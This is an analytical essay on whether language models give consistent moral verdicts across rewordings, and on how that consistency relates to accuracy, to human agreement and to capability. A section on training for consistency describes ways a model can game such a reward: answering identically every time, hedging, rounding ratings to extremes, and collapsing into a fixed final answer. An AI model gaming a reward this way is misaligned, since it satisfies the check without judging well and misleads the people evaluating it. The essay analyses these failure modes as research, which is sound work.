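The most disputable premise is that the question has exactly one right verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people can disagree on many moral matters. They claim that on such matters there is often no single correct answer, and that moral ground truth is generally unattainable outside extreme cases.

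The argument from inconsistency to error still works if a right verdict exists but nobody can establish it, and Fluri and colleagues designed their checks for this situation. The argument fails only if there is no single right verdict. Disagreement among reasonable people does not prove that, since people can disagree reasonably about a question that has an answer, as historians and doctors often do.

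A dilemma may also have two permissible options, in which case whether a flip shows an error depends on what the verdicts mean. If "yes" means only that Dana may report the colleague, and "no" that she may keep quiet, both can be right and a flip shows no error. If "yes" means that she is obliged to report him, and "no" that she is obliged not to, both are wrong, and the right verdict, that she may do either, was not among the available answers. On this second reading, a model that always answered "yes" would be consistent but wrong every time.

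On the more lenient reading, the minimum error rate applies only to dilemmas with one acceptable verdict. Suppose a model's verdicts flip on 12% of pairs, with 9 percentage points from dilemmas where either verdict is acceptable and 3 from dilemmas where only one is. The error rate is then at least 1.5%, rather than 6% (own calculation). To make this correction, a researcher has to know which verdicts are acceptable for each dilemma, and few studies have tried to find out. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard and 28 measured consistency, but only 10 assessed whether verdicts fell within acceptable moral limits.

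### What is wrong with the pair

Giving both verdicts may be a fault even if each is acceptable by itself. Snoswell and colleagues describe a reasonable agent as one whose verdicts stay within an acceptable range, who can give adequate reasons for them, who treats morally similar situations consistently, and whose mistakes are reasonable. They value consistency because it helps people cooperate. Others can predict how a consistent agent will respond to a given moral reason and rely on it to act on reasons it has accepted, even if its verdicts are wrong.

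Nokhiz and colleagues argue that three moral traditions presuppose that an agent's commitments do not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. Duty-based ethics requires principles that apply to everyone alike, outcome-based ethics requires a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethics requires integrity of character. Arbitrary variation would then be a fault in the agent, but it would not make either verdict false. Inconsistency can also be unfair to other people. If one accounts clerk reports a colleague and another stays silent only because they typed different synonyms when asking for advice, one colleague loses his job and the other keeps his. The one who loses his job could fairly object even if both pieces of advice were defensible.

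Some consistency checks don't need a single right verdict. In the bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues assumed only that a worse criminal record could not strengthen a suspect's case, a rule that strict and lenient judges can both accept. GPT-3.5-turbo broke the rule for 78 of 1,560 suspects, denying bail on the real record and granting it on a worse one. No sensible standard supports both verdicts, though a strict judge could defend the denial and a lenient one could defend granting bail.

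Another way to get a single right verdict is to fix the moral theory in advance. "What would a utilitarian tell Dana to do?" has a more definite answer than "What should Dana do?", although utilitarians disagree too. Nokhiz and colleagues tested consistency within a theory. For each school of thought, they asked three fairly small open models three questions per scenario. They then translated the replies into logical statements, with help from AI agents and human annotators, and counted the pairs that contradicted each other. The contradiction rate reached 78% in the worst case.

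That figure does not establish an error rate for verdicts. The three questions were not paraphrases, because their framing brought out slightly different moral tensions. Also, if three replies each answer yes or no, at most two of the three pairs (67%) can disagree, so a rate of 78% must include contradictions about something else, such as a supporting claim or a condition (own calculation). Such a contradiction means that one of the claims is false, but the advice could still be sound.

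### Is a varying model just uncertain?

Another objection is that a flip may not be a fault, even if there is one right verdict. Suppose the reasons for and against reporting are almost evenly balanced. A model that answers yes in 58% of replies seems to reflect this better than one that always answers yes, which makes a close call look settled. If thousands of people ask, the model that always answers yes also pushes all of them in the same direction.

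A model loses some accuracy by varying its answers. Suppose it is 58% confident of yes on each of many dilemmas, and yes is right in 58% of them. It would be wrong 42% of the time if it always answered yes, and 49% of the time if it answered yes in a random 58% of cases and no in the rest. The difference disappears at 50% confidence and peaks at 12.5 points at 75% (own calculation). One could accept that loss to give an honest picture of the uncertainty.

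But hardly anyone would see the full spread of replies. A researcher who samples a hundred replies learns that the model is divided, but Dana asks once and gets a plain yes or a plain no. A reply such as "It's close, but I lean slightly towards reporting him" would serve her better. A model can give that reply every time and under every wording, so it can be uncertain without being inconsistent. This seems to me the best answer to the objection, but it works only if the format allows such replies. If the model must choose between yes and no and is evenly divided, it has no consistent way to express its uncertainty.

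The objection is much stronger for model B than for model A. Model B answers yes 60% of the time under four wordings and 50% under the fifth, which could reflect a fairly stable degree of confidence. Model A answers yes 90% of the time under wording 1 and 10% under wording 4. If these rates express its confidence, it goes from nearly sure that Dana should report her colleague to nearly sure that she should not when the wording changes. Whatever the right degree of confidence is, the two rates differ from it by an average of at least 40 percentage points (own calculation).

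Fluri and colleagues tested whether models state their uncertainty consistently across wordings by asking for a probability under several paraphrases of each forecasting question. GPT-4's answers to the same question differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo's in 30.8%. Repeating the identical question showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of these large gaps. Both models are long out of date, but the graded moral ratings that Huang collected from recent models also varied between forms of the question. Asking for a degree of confidence therefore makes the uncertainty visible but doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

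### Consistent and wrong

Consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate, even if inconsistency implies error. When the flip rate is zero, the average error rate equals *b*, the share of dilemmas on which both verdicts are wrong, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

A model that answers "permissible" to every dilemma in a set where 30% of the acts are impermissible has a flip rate of zero and an error rate of 30%. A second model flips on 20% of pairs but never gets both wordings wrong, so its error rate is 10% (own calculation). Anyone choosing on consistency alone would pick the first model, which makes three times as many mistakes. This matters most when developers train models for consistency, because always giving the same answer may be easier to learn than judging well.

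### What training for consistency would reward

Oesterheld hopes that consistency could serve as a reward signal for training philosophical competence. People disagree about the answers to philosophical questions, so they cannot easily reward a model for getting them right, but they often agree about which answers have to match. Models can also write and check the paraphrases, so the method needs little human labour. He regards it as an open question whether optimising for consistency would make a model reason better.

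The most obvious way to game the reward is to give the same answer to every question. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), which concerns questions about images, shows in a short proof that if the reward is 1 whenever two versions of a question get the same answer, a model that always gives one fixed answer earns the full reward. The paper's remedy is to give the reward only when the answers are also correct. This requires an answer key, which disputed dilemmas lack, but developers could apply the condition to clear moral cases mixed in among them.

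Rewarding a model for consistent answers can eventually make it less accurate, as has happened in mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first, accuracy on other problems rose about as fast as it did with training on the correct answers. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as the reward for agreement jumped. By then the model was producing near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, but this again requires an answer key.

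Before a model reaches that extreme, a reward for agreement can turn a slight preference into a fixed verdict. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed this mathematically for a single problem. Without enough pressure to keep producing different answers, the model almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start of training. That pressure can keep the correct answer among the samples, but pressure that treats all answers alike cannot correct a majority that was wrong at the start.

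In Dana's dilemma, a reward for agreement would turn model B's 60% into a certain yes and erase the evidence that the question was close. For model A, the result depends on which answers the reward compares. If it compares only repeats of the same wording, the model would always answer yes under three wordings and no under the other two. Its test-retest stability would be perfect, but its flip rate across wordings would rise slightly, as it does with a low temperature or a majority vote. A reward for agreement should therefore compare answers across wordings.

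Results from mathematics give some reason for optimism about using consistency as a training reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), plain majority voting led to a sharp drop in accuracy, whereas a method that also used rephrased questions kept accuracy stable on both the original and rephrased versions. But a model that always gives the same answer also agrees across paraphrases, so rephrasing doesn't remove the incentive to do that, even if it made this harder to learn in these experiments. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that training on such substitute rewards worked when the model's earlier training had covered the subject well, and otherwise failed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without labels works. In mathematics, at least, researchers can check whether the majority is usually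 right.

*Hedging* is a subtler way to earn the reward. "It depends on your values" fits any dilemma under any wording, so a model that always gave this answer would never change its verdict. Honest statements of uncertainty, by contrast, vary from one dilemma to the next. Clear cases expose the difference, because a model that expresses uncertainty about whether to stop for a pedestrian is not being careful.

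Extreme ratings can lower an inconsistency score that divides the variation between paraphrases by the variation across the whole test, as Oesterheld's does. Suppose a model rates half of a set of arguments 0.4 and the other half 0.6, and rewording raises each rating by 0.05. The squared shift is 0.0025 and the variance across arguments is 0.01, which gives an inconsistency score of 0.25. If the model rounds every rating to 0 or 1, the shift disappears and the score falls to zero (own calculation). The model is no better at judging arguments, and its ratings no longer show how close the two groups were.

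A model can also improve on the consistency check it is trained for and get worse on others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together, as a rough stand-in for training. Large violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to one fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large gaps between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They treat this as slight evidence that improving one kind of consistency does not necessarily improve the others.

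The closest evidence on moral verdicts comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity*. The researchers rewarded a small Gemma model for the quality of its moral arguments, as judged by the model itself. Its verdicts became more consistent when the answer options swapped places, although the training did not reward consistency. The model did not hedge more, and its share of indirect replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But it accepted the user's framing of the problem more often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%) and was slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable (53.4%, down from 56.5%). The greater consistency also did not extend to comparing pairs of arguments, where the trained model's preference changed with their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%.

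The researchers also gave the original model four worked examples in the prompt, without training it. This cut the flip rate on the ambiguous dilemmas to 2.1%, the lowest of any version, trained or not. But the same prompt led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5, and to accept the user's framing in 29% of posts.

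## How consistency relates to accuracy, human agreement and capability

If moral questions have right answers, a model that changes its verdict on the same question must sometimes be wrong. But we need data to learn whether more consistent models are usually more accurate or agree more with people, and whether newer models are more consistent. Most of the available data are correlations between a consistency score and some other score, and noise and small samples make these easy to misread.

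### What noise does to a correlation

When a researcher compares models, the reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the models, as opposed to measurement noise. If two scores have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$ and independent errors, the correlation between them will come out at about

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Psychologists call this shrinkage *attenuation*. A true correlation of 0.6 between scores with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 will look like 0.40 (own calculation).

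Small consistency tests severely attenuate the correlation between consistency and accuracy. Suppose the true flip rates of a group of models average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A test with ten paraphrase pairs per model, like the one in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, would measure those rates with a reliability of about 0.16. Even if accuracy were perfectly correlated with the true flip rate, the observed correlation would be only about 0.4 in magnitude. With 500 pairs, the observed correlation would be about 0.95 (own calculations). A weak correlation from a small test is therefore poor evidence that consistency and accuracy are unrelated.

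Researchers can estimate how reliable the model's answers and the human ratings are, and correct the correlation between them for noise. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four recent models to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings. For the average scenario, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the ratings in a survey of more than 25,000 people was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey and for variation between a model's repeated answers raised the range to 0.26 to 0.40. Noise therefore explains only a little of the disagreement, and asking the models more often would not remove the rest.

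The correction deals only with random error. A perfectly reliable score may still measure the wrong thing, and then its correlation with accuracy is poor evidence about consistency. Lin adopts a strict definition of validity from psychometrics, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. He points out that if training makes a model endorse whatever sounds socially desirable, its answers to different items will resemble one another, and a questionnaire can then have a high reliability coefficient without measuring any particular trait.

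The correlation between consistency and accuracy also depends on whether it is computed across models, prompts or dilemmas. A buyer can use the correlation across models to decide whether to prefer the steadier model. A developer who wants to improve one model needs the correlation across prompts, to see whether the prompts that make it steadier also make it more accurate. A user deciding whether to trust a model's steady answers more than its unsteady ones needs the correlation across dilemmas. These correlations can differ in size and even in sign. For example, if larger models are both steadier and more accurate, consistency and accuracy will correlate across models even if making any one model steadier does nothing for its accuracy.

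### Nine models cannot show independence

Bonagiri and colleagues claim that consistency and accuracy are independent problems. To test this, they applied SaGE, their score for the similarity of free-form answers to paraphrased questions, to two benchmarks with known answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the sensible continuation of a text from four options, and they used about 1,000 of its items. They plotted SaGE against accuracy for nine models, all now obsolete, and saw no significant correlation. They do not print the correlations, but these can be calculated from their table of scores (own calculation).

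| Benchmark | Correlation of SaGE with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | −0.47 to 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.62 | −0.07 to 0.91 |

The data do not support the claim of independence. Both intervals include zero, so neither correlation is significant, but they also include very strong positive correlations, and the best estimate on HellaSwag is fairly strong. With nine models, a researcher would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time. Showing that a correlation lies between −0.3 and 0.3 would require at least 44 models, even if the observed value were exactly zero (own calculations).

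These correlations don't support a positive relation either. The TruthfulQA correlation falls to 0.12 without OPT-1.3b and rises to 0.37 without Mistral-7B. The HellaSwag correlation comes almost entirely from a gap between two groups. The five OPT models, which were not trained to follow instructions, all have SaGE scores near 0.16, while the other four models score from 0.29 to 0.56 and are also more accurate. Within the OPT family the correlation is −0.81, because SaGE fell slightly as the models grew and their accuracy rose from 31% to 71%. Among the other four it is 0.08 (own calculations). Training models to follow instructions could have raised both SaGE and accuracy without either affecting the other.

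SaGE scores depend on more than the answer itself, so a model could answer every question correctly and still get a modest score.

### Do steadier raters judge arguments better?

Oesterheld ran a more informative experiment, on philosophical arguments rather than moral dilemmas. He used the LMCA dataset, in which models rate critiques of arguments, and had models slightly reword some of the critiques. He approved 398 rewrites by hand. His inconsistency score is an unbiased estimate of the squared difference between a model's average ratings of the two versions, divided by the variance of all its ratings. He compared this score with the model's judging loss, a weighted rate of ranking two critiques in the wrong order. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent models tend to judge better.

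He calculated the correlation across models and then, for each of two models, across prompts (the intervals are own calculations).

| Compared | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, without one outlier | 32 | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Prompts for GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Prompts for Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.22 |

The outlier was a Qwen model about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it cuts the correlation across models to 0.19, but the rank correlation, which ignores how extreme a value is, hardly changes (0.36 without it and 0.35 with it). Oesterheld concludes that better models are probably more consistent, but that the relation can't be strong, since the small GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent. Many of the models also come from the same few companies, so they are not independent observations and the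 interval is too narrow.

Scores on this dataset closely follow general capability, so capability could explain both low loss and high consistency. A commenter on the post who works on similar questions raises this objection. Comparing prompts while keeping the model fixed avoids this problem. Oesterheld built the prompts by randomly combining expert-written instructions and worked examples. He also varied the temperature, which he later thought was a mistake, but temperature did not correlate significantly with either score, so it probably didn't produce the result.

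A correlation of 0.24 is small but could still be useful. If both scores follow a bell curve, the most consistent of 116 prompts would on average produce judgments about 0.6 standard deviations better than those from a typical prompt (own calculation). Measurement error may also hide a stronger relation, since Oesterheld reports that the margins of error for individual prompts nearly all overlap. If each score had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.48. More ratings per critique could show whether the relation is stronger, though only for the small model and the kind of prompt he tested.

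The Haiku 3 result is discouraging but doesn't contradict the one for GPT-5 Nano. A difference this large between the two correlations would arise by chance about one time in nine (own calculation). Anthropic retired Haiku 3 before Oesterheld could finish collecting data, so nobody can check the difference with more data.

### Repeatable judges and biased judges

Whether consistency predicts accuracy may depend on the kind of consistency measured. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges that choose the better of two responses. They report a "consistency–bias paradox", in which a judge can give the same verdict almost every time and still favour the response in a particular position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled with human preferences, with a Krippendorff's alpha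 of 0.992 across repeated runs. But it also had the largest position bias. Its share of wins for the first-listed response was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, where the labels record which response is objectively correct. The three most repeatable were Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini and Claude had the highest agreement with the correct labels (kappas of 0.841 and 0.875), while Qwen had the third lowest (0.289). These results only partly support the paper's claim that the most reproducible judges are among the least valid.

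The paper lists test-retest reliability and order-flip rates for 17 of the judges, so each measure can be compared with the judges' agreement with the labels (own calculation).

| | Correlation of kappa with test-retest reliability | Correlation of kappa with order-flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (correct answers) | 0.32 | −0.89 |
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 0.19 | −0.74 |

Judges that kept their choice when the two responses swapped places were much more accurate and agreed more with people. Test-retest reliability, or how consistently a judge repeats its choice on an identical prompt, was a far weaker predictor of both. Much of this contrast comes from one judge, Qwen 3 8B. Without it, the correlation between test-retest reliability and accuracy on JudgeBench rises from 0.32 to 0.60, while the correlation between order flips and accuracy stays at −0.86. Norman and colleagues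 also ran everything at temperature zero, where repeated runs don't show how close a judge's decision was.

The strong correlation is partly arithmetic, because a judge's average error rate is at least half its flip rate. GPT-4o-mini reversed 38% of its JudgeBench verdicts, so its average error rate had to be at least 19%. It disagreed with the labels in about 32% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 reversed 2% of its verdicts and disagreed with the labels in about 4% of cases. Repeatability is less closely linked to accuracy here, since most judges rarely changed their answer to an identical prompt.

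For moral verdicts, a model's consistency under rewording or reordering is probably a better indicator of its quality than its consistency under resampling. This is uncertain because JudgeBench covers subjects like mathematics and coding, and nobody can compute the first row of that table for disputed dilemmas.

### Models waver where people are divided

Individual items can be compared when human ratings show how close each case is. *Consistency Is Not Validity* tested its small model as a judge, before training it on moral arguments, using 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, each pair on a single topic. Crowd workers had rated every argument, so the gap between a pair's ratings measures how strongly people preferred one argument over the other. The judge saw each pair in both orders. The table compares the small Gemma model (4B) with a larger one (31B).

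| | 4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changed with the order, human ratings close | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Choice changed with the order, human ratings far apart | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Steady choice matched the human favourite, ratings close | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Steady choice matched the human favourite, ratings far apart | 93.3% | 95.0% |

Both models changed their choice more often where people had only a weak preference, so inconsistency on an item is some evidence that people find it close. Consistency is much weaker evidence that people have a clear preference, because the larger model still kept its choice on more than 80% of the pairs with close human ratings. Those steady choices matched the human favourite only slightly more often than chance, so a steady verdict on a divisive dilemma does not show that most people would agree with it.

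Over all pairs, steady choices matched the human favourite 78.5% of the time for the small model and 80.4% for the large one. The paper correctly concludes that size mainly improves consistency, not accuracy on the steady pairs. But the large model still agrees with people more often overall, because it had no steady choice on only 10.7% of pairs, compared with 33.5% for the small one. A choice that changes with the order is right exactly half the time. If those pairs and the few ties count as half right, the small model matches the human favourite 69% of the time and the large one 77% (own calculation). Most of this eight-point gap comes from the large model's greater consistency.

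On pairs where the small model had a steady choice both before and after training, its accuracy barely changed (82.4% before, 82.2% after). But after training, it had no steady choice on 47.3% of all pairs. Measuring accuracy only on steady pairs would have missed this.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found a correlation across dilemmas, between entropy and later flips. It does not involve right answers or human consensus, so a user can use it to identify which answers are more likely to flip, but not which are mistaken.

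### Steady reasons and correct verdicts

Consistency can also mean sticking to one kind of reason while working towards a verdict. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps. A second model divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories, which stress duty, outcomes, character or one of two kinds of social agreement. Their Moral Representation Consistency score combines three quantities:

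$$\text{MRC}=\tfrac13\bigl[\text{stability}+(1-\text{drift})+(1-H_{\text{norm}})\bigr]$$

*Stability* is the share of steps led by the most common leading theory, *drift* is the share of transitions at which the leading theory changes, and $H_{\text{norm}}$ is the normalised entropy of the points over the whole answer. If the leading theories are duty, character, outcomes and duty, stability is 0.5 and drift is 1. With a typical entropy of 0.93, the score is about 0.19. If duty led at every step with the same entropy, the score would be about 0.69 (own calculation). The score measures the reasons within a single answer and does not show whether the verdict would change if someone asked again.

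An earlier abstract by Huang, Kwak and An reported that the score correlated at 0.715 with a language model's coherence ratings. The revised paper reports 0.961 on 113 answers, but says that this is not independent validation. The rating model was given the label of the leading theory at each step and was instructed to score answers 80–100 for keeping to one theory and 20–50 for switching. This is much the same rule as the formula, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

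People who rated the same kind of material saw no such difference. Three annotators, who did not see the labels, gave average coherence ratings of 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 to the three categories of answer that the score is supposed to separate. Their ratings were noisy, with an intraclass correlation of 0.395. By the attenuation formula, that much noise would shrink a true correlation by a little over a third, which hardly explains a difference of almost zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may not notice switches between theories, or that a single rating from 0 to 100 was too coarse to capture them. Either way, nobody has shown that the score measures coherence as people understand it.

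Consistency is weakly related to accuracy. Across three models, answers that kept the same leading theory throughout matched the benchmark's label 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers that switched at every step. The gap was 6.7 percentage points for GPT-5, 1.8 for Qwen2.5-72B and −2.2 for Llama-3.3-70B.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, enforcing consistency did not bring the accuracy gain that the positive correlation for GPT-5 might have suggested. They told six OpenAI models either to use a single ethical theory or to reason freely. The restriction lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4% when the models worked step by step, and made almost no difference when they didn't. The 53.4% is an average over all five theories, some of which may suit a given scenario badly, so it doesn't show that sticking to a well-chosen theory would do harm.

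Attempts at persuasion also changed the judgment more often when the answer had switched theories (88.3% of attempts) than when it had not (68.3%). The reported p-value of 0.015 overstates the strength of the evidence, because it was calculated as if the 120 attempts were independent, although they came from only 40 answers.

### How steady are people?

A model's flip rate is easier to interpret when compared with a human one. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants judged the same acts again after about a week, they changed roughly 14% of their judgments, and their ratings correlated at 0.66 between rounds.

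These figures limit how well any model can agree with individual people. If 0.66 is the reliability of a single rating, a model that perfectly predicted each person's average rating over many rounds would correlate with one round at only $\sqrt{0.66}$, or 0.81. If people change 14% of their yes/no judgments between rounds, a model that always gave each person's more usual answer would match a single round in 86% of cases if the changes are concentrated in a few dilemmas, and in 92% if they are spread evenly (own calculations). A model that agrees with 85% of individual judgments may therefore be close to the maximum.

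The limit is much less severe when the human figure is an average. In the survey that Eriksson and colleagues used, each society's rating of a scenario is an average over many people, so most of the individual fluctuation cancels out. This is one reason the correction for noise changed their correlations so little.

Comparing the stability of models and people directly requires more care. DeepSeek V3 did not give the same verdict in all three runs on 13.4% of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's dilemmas, whereas the human figure of 14% compares only two rounds. Two DeepSeek answers to the same dilemma would disagree at least 8.9% of the time, and more often only if some dilemmas got three different verdicts (own calculation). DeepSeek also ran at a temperature of 0.4 and judged different dilemmas from the human participants. The participants had a week to reconsider, so some of their changes may have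 been improvements.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same dilemmas and answer options twice, then compare each respondent's two answers. People would need a delay between answers so that they don't just remember the first one, and each model answer would come from a new conversation at the temperature its users get. To measure the effect of wording, the researcher would show the same people both wordings and subtract the changes that occur even when the wording stays the same, as for the model. Disagreement between people is the wrong baseline because two people can hold opposite but stable views.

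### Are newer and larger models steadier?

The clearest evidence again comes from models that act as judges. Norman and colleagues provide consistency data for 17 judges, eight released in 2026 and nine in 2024 or 2025. The table gives averages for the two groups (own calculation).

| | Released 2024–2025 | Released 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order-flip rate, JudgeBench | 22% | 12% |
| Order-flip rate, MT-Bench | 10% | 9% |
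| Test-retest reliability, JudgeBench | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.93 |

On the harder benchmark, the newer judges changed their choice about half as often as the older ones when the responses swapped places, but they were no more repeatable on identical prompts. The older group contains more small, cheap models, so size may explain part of the difference, but comparable models also improved. The order-flip rate on JudgeBench fell from 14.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 8.5% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 18.1% for GPT-4.1 to 10.5% for GPT-5.4. Size still mattered among the newer models, since GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 19.6%. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where they could, so the figures may not hold for models that reason at length.

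The commenter on Oesterheld's post also reports that consistency across rephrasings rises clearly with capability, but that consistency was surprisingly low when the researchers asked which of two things had more of some quality and then which had less. The commenter gives no figures.

There is little evidence that newer models give more consistent moral verdicts. In the test of thinking modes, five recent models each kept their verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, but the test included no older models for comparison. It also included ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in the demographic details of the people involved. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict between versions on three scenarios and GPT-5.5 on two. With reasoning, each did so on one. These differences of one or two scenarios could easily be due to chance.

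Greater capability does not seem to bring models closer to human moral opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the weight that models give to different moral concerns with the average in a representative sample of US adults. For every major company, larger and more capable models were further from that average. The author calls the results preliminary because they rest on few questions and few responses per model. In the comparison with 90 societies, GPT-5.4 identified cultural differences slightly less well than the older GPT-5, with an average correlation of 0.24 against 0.27.
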